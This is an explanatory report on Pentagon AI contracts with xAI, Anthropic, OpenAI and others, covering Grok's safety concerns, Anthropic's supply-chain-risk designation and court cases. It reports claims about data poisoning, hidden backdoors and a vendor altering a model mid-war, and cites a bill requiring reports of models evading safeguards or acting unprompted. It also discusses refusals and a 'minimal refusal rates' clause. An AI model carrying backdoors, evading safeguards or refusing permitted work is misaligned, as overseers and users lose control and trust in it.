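The Pentagon had been developing the programme since the Biden administration, but Glenn Parham, a former AI technical lead at the CDAO, said the office had not talked to X or xAI by the time he left in March 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*. The article attributes the remark that the contract "came out of nowhere" to a second, unnamed official. It may have misread NBC's report, whose headline mentions only one "former defense employee". If so, both statements came from Parham, who was well placed to know what happened up to March but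 not afterwards.

Parham's account is credible, but it does not show that the CDAO broke its rules. If the awards came through the office's rolling call for frontier AI, a company that first approached the CDAO in April could have applied on time, even if its rivals had been talking to officials for months.

People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the CDAO had declined to pursue any use of Grok under the Biden administration. This may also explain why Parham saw no talks with xAI. Officials thought Grok's safeguards were weak and that xAI did too little red teaming, in which a company attacks its own model to find flaws. They also had trouble tracing the data xAI used for training. The CDAO may have had good reasons to change its mind, such as a better model, but it did not give any when it announced the award.

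### Objections to Grok on Pentagon networks

In January 2026 Hegseth announced at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Six Democratic senators objected in a letter of 9 February, published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026). By then Grok had caused another scandal by producing fake pornographic images of real people, including children. The senators asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed these incidents or compared Grok with other models before the announcement.

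The senators also raised a problem that arose after the CDAO made the award. SpaceX, itself a defence contractor, had just acquired xAI, and they asked whether SpaceX, X or any third party would be able to see what military staff typed into Grok and Grok's answers.

Two weeks later xAI signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, where Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the Pentagon's condition of "all lawful use", which Anthropic had refused.

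Officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok in the preceding months, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The Pentagon team responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, stepped down that February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter said. Johnson did not confirm this and pointed the newspaper to a farewell post praising his team.

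In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. The review deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. xAI has released new models since then, so the findings may not apply to its current ones.

People who had more recently reviewed Grok "in the government setting" told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system relies on. Their account may be more relevant than earlier tests because it is the closest thing to a reported test of the government version, but it is an anonymous summary that does not show how large the difference was.

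Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted Grok out of the government altogether. Its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes the group's third letter to the White House budget office, sent that February and signed by more than 30 organisations.

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 15 March, drawing on the Journal's report. She asked for the classified agreement, the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI, and an account of how it had dealt with the concerns of the NSA, the GSA and Johnson. She also asked whether the Pentagon had formally tested Grok, and how it would prevent Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. She was worried partly because hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had been found in Google's search results in 2025. That was an embarrassing failure in a consumer service, but it is weak evidence about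 a model on an isolated military network.

In June 2026 a court case over pollution revealed more about how the military was using Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over gas turbines at an xAI data centre, and the Justice Department argued that shutting off the power would harm military operations. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, testified that Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, was using Grok. He credited the "Grok Gov Model" with "greatly increased operational efficiency".

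Stanley also said that Maven's software had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That figure does not show how well Grok performs, because it is for the whole system and Maven originally ran on Claude. It also measures speed, whereas Warren had asked about mistakes. The government was trying to protect xAI's power supply, so it had a strong reason to stress Grok's value.

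When Warren (2026) wrote on 6 July, the Pentagon held classified agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, xAI's new owner. Her questions now covered all eight. She asked for the full contract terms, including how xAI's February terms differed from the later ones, and for details of any internal tests comparing the accuracy of different models. She objected that the Pentagon had presented the number of employees using AI as evidence of success.

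The Pentagon may have answered some of these letters privately. A spokesperson said in September 2025 that it "responds directly to the author", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. But in July 2026 Warren complained of a "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers".

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes as secure in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Both had clearance to handle sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. That clearance addresses part of Warren's concern about leaks, but it does not establish that Grok's answers are accurate or unbiased, because it concerns the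 security of the systems that hold the data.

### The case for including xAI

In public, the Pentagon mostly responded with enthusiasm. In July 2025 it told Fortune that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other winners, and in February 2026 its spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion". xAI said in its announcement that it was excited to contribute to the country that had made the company possible, but it did not respond to questions from Fortune, DefenseScoop or the Journal.

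A better argument for the award than either of them made in those replies is that having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one raises its prices, falls behind or refuses a condition. Warren herself had called for competition in May 2025, and xAI's inclusion added a competitor. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 strengthened this argument, because Anthropic was then the only company with a model on classified systems.

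The equal ceilings also count against the suspicion of favouritism, since xAI could receive no more than any of its three rivals. In Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said the equal awards suggested the Pentagon would compare the models and stop using inferior ones. That is a reasonable way to run a prototype programme, but it works only if the Pentagon tests the models well, and it does not explain why xAI got one of the four places.

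Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticized both Anthropic and xAI. It objected that Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses in training, draws on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including rights to housing and paid holidays, and encourages attention to non-western perspectives. It argued that a model for the US military should reflect American values. It also complained that xAI had disclosed too little about Grok's values for anyone to judge them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a think tank, considered xAI the bigger problem and pointed to reports that Grok deferred to Musk on some issues.

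The criticism of Claude has the same weakness as the argument based on Grok's posts. Anthropic's government models have looser safeguards than its public ones, and Reason acknowledged that the company had not published the government models' modified constitutions. Chilson thought it "highly unlikely" that the internal settings of any of the models would endanger national security. That was easier to believe in July 2025, when the Pentagon had announced only prototypes, than after Grok joined a targeting programme.

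Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal in February 2026 that Grok and Claude were not yet equal in all the capabilities that matter to the military. But officials had found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

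## What became of the four awards?

By December 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI had gone from building prototypes to supplying models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had reached those networks first, but it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and began replacing Claude. Anthropic won one lawsuit over the designation and lost another.

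### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which opened in December 2025. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used it by the following May. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the platform. Much of what the public knows about those talks comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

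Military users already had access to Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

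Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on using Claude for weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes new kinds of monitoring possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

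The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add rules of its own. Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to making that call in the middle of an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stressing the "operational uncertainty" when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

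In practice, Anthropic had little control over how the military used Claude. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see how Claude was being used nor switch it off. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. This lack of control weakens the Pentagon's complaint about a veto, but it also means the limits were a weaker safeguard than they sound, because they depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

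### From ultimatum to designation

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

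Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Michael then finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive who had questioned a military use of Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a new contract, "I think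 we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The California case concerned section 3252 of title 10, which lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. Judge Lin suspended the designation under that section on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company arguing openly about its contract.

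The technical case for the designation had also shrunk. Anthropic showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot reach it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government then stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere in real time, and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could attempt that, so only the Pentagon's loss of trust was particular to Anthropic. She concluded that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. They had also skipped steps the law requires, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures they had considered. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

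Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing an active military conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

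The judges' questions in May help explain the result. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But nobody can fully see inside GPT, Gemini or Grok either, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. The government's lawyer in Washington, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and on a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is a good reason to avoid depending on Anthropic, particularly when the military will want a new model every few months, but it is much less clear that it is the kind of threat Congress had in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking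 for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed the other way.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

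For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's judgment against the wider bans remains in force. It is less clear what happened to the July 2025 award. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

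### The companies that replaced Claude

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The Intercept found in the released papers that the amendment lets the Pentagon place OpenAI engineers with combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

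OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". He said he shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and after a public backlash he asked Michael to rework the text. The new wording bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. It also bars deliberately tracking them with purchased data, such as phone locations from a data broker. Neither side had formally signed the revision when Axios reported it.

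This looks close to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, and Altman urged the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms. A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic had refused reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas". The wording is looser than a flat ban because it covers only intentional surveillance. Anthropic had also feared that Claude would gather more about Americans than its user intended. The Intercept argues that the OpenAI deal ultimately permits whatever the government considers legal. OpenAI disagrees, and told the site that its signed agreement excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

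xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days before OpenAI, and Google followed. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (by then xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection is a start-up that makes open-weight models. Martin's report that day lists only seven, without Oracle, but Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, includes it.

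By 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and the Pentagon expected to finish that month, Michael told reporters. Maven, the targeting programme, had switched months earlier. Michael thought it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, because the best model changes so often. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so his account of what users preferred needs some independent support.

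Other officials were less satisfied with the tools they had. One said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that they could do as much in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's limits more than its models, complaining that the platform could not connect to an inbox or be used to build agents. Agents were the main purpose of the July 2025 awards. However, the Pentagon was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July 2026, so access may have been uneven.

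The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. On 1 May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" but said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The released papers also started an argument about how compliant the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's models to be. A document labelled P00003, an expanded version of the 2025 agreement, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that they agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

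When The Intercept asked whether the document was final, the government's lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one but gave no date. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and dropped it when OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

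OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's, which does not rule out an earlier contract that is no longer active. But OpenAI says the Pentagon did ask for such models. Whether OpenAI ever agreed will remain uncertain until the government releases the signed P00003. The February amendment for classified networks does not resolve this, because all the text under the same heading is blacked out.

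Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean removing refusals that are sensible for the public but would obstruct military work. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help rank targets for a drone strike. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military model needs fewer refusals than a public one, but "minimal" sets no lower limit on refusals, and the published text does not say which requests the model should still refuse.

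### Did Washington treat DeepSeek better than Anthropic?

In early March 2026, Axios reported in *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* that the Pentagon had not designated DeepSeek a supply chain risk. The contrast with Anthropic was striking because officials usually apply that label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

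The charge was wrong about the Pentagon's own systems. Axios mentioned that the Navy and the Pentagon had banned DeepSeek's chatbot, but it did not mention that Congress had gone further in section 1532 of the 2026 defence act. By March the deadline for ordering DeepSeek's removal from Pentagon systems had passed, so designating the company would have added little on those systems. The statute is also harder to undo than a designation, because Congress would have to change the law, whereas Hegseth could withdraw Anthropic's designation himself.

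Axios had a point about the rules outside the Pentagon. Section 1532 lets defence contractors use DeepSeek in their other business, but Hegseth's post barred them from any dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, these rules let a company that made aircraft parts for the Air Force run its civilian help desk on DeepSeek but barred it from buying Claude for the same job. The government later conceded that no statute supported this part of Hegseth's order, and Lin's injunction stopped it after four weeks. Trump's order also covered every civilian agency at once, while Homeland Security did not tell those agencies to remove DeepSeek until July.

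The stated reasons also differ. The case against DeepSeek is based on Chinese law, data sent to China and what a Chinese developer might have hidden in a model. Officials had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but later distrusted it because of its contract terms and its conduct in a dispute. The two companies' positions had diverged again by autumn, when civilian agencies were under orders to remove DeepSeek but Lin had struck down the order against Claude.

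### What Congress has proposed

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, any theft or sabotage, and any case in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. According to Vincent, they would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and serious flaws within seven days of recognising them as serious, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

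Each of the July 2025 awards would meet the $100 million threshold if it refers to ceilings, but none would on its own if it refers to money committed, since the Pentagon initially committed about $2 million to each. The companies would still be reporting on themselves, which Khlaaf had criticised in the original contracts, although the Pentagon can check a report of stolen weights more easily than a forecast about future models. None of the duties Vincent describes would restrict what the military does with a model, so existing law and each company's contract would still set any limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
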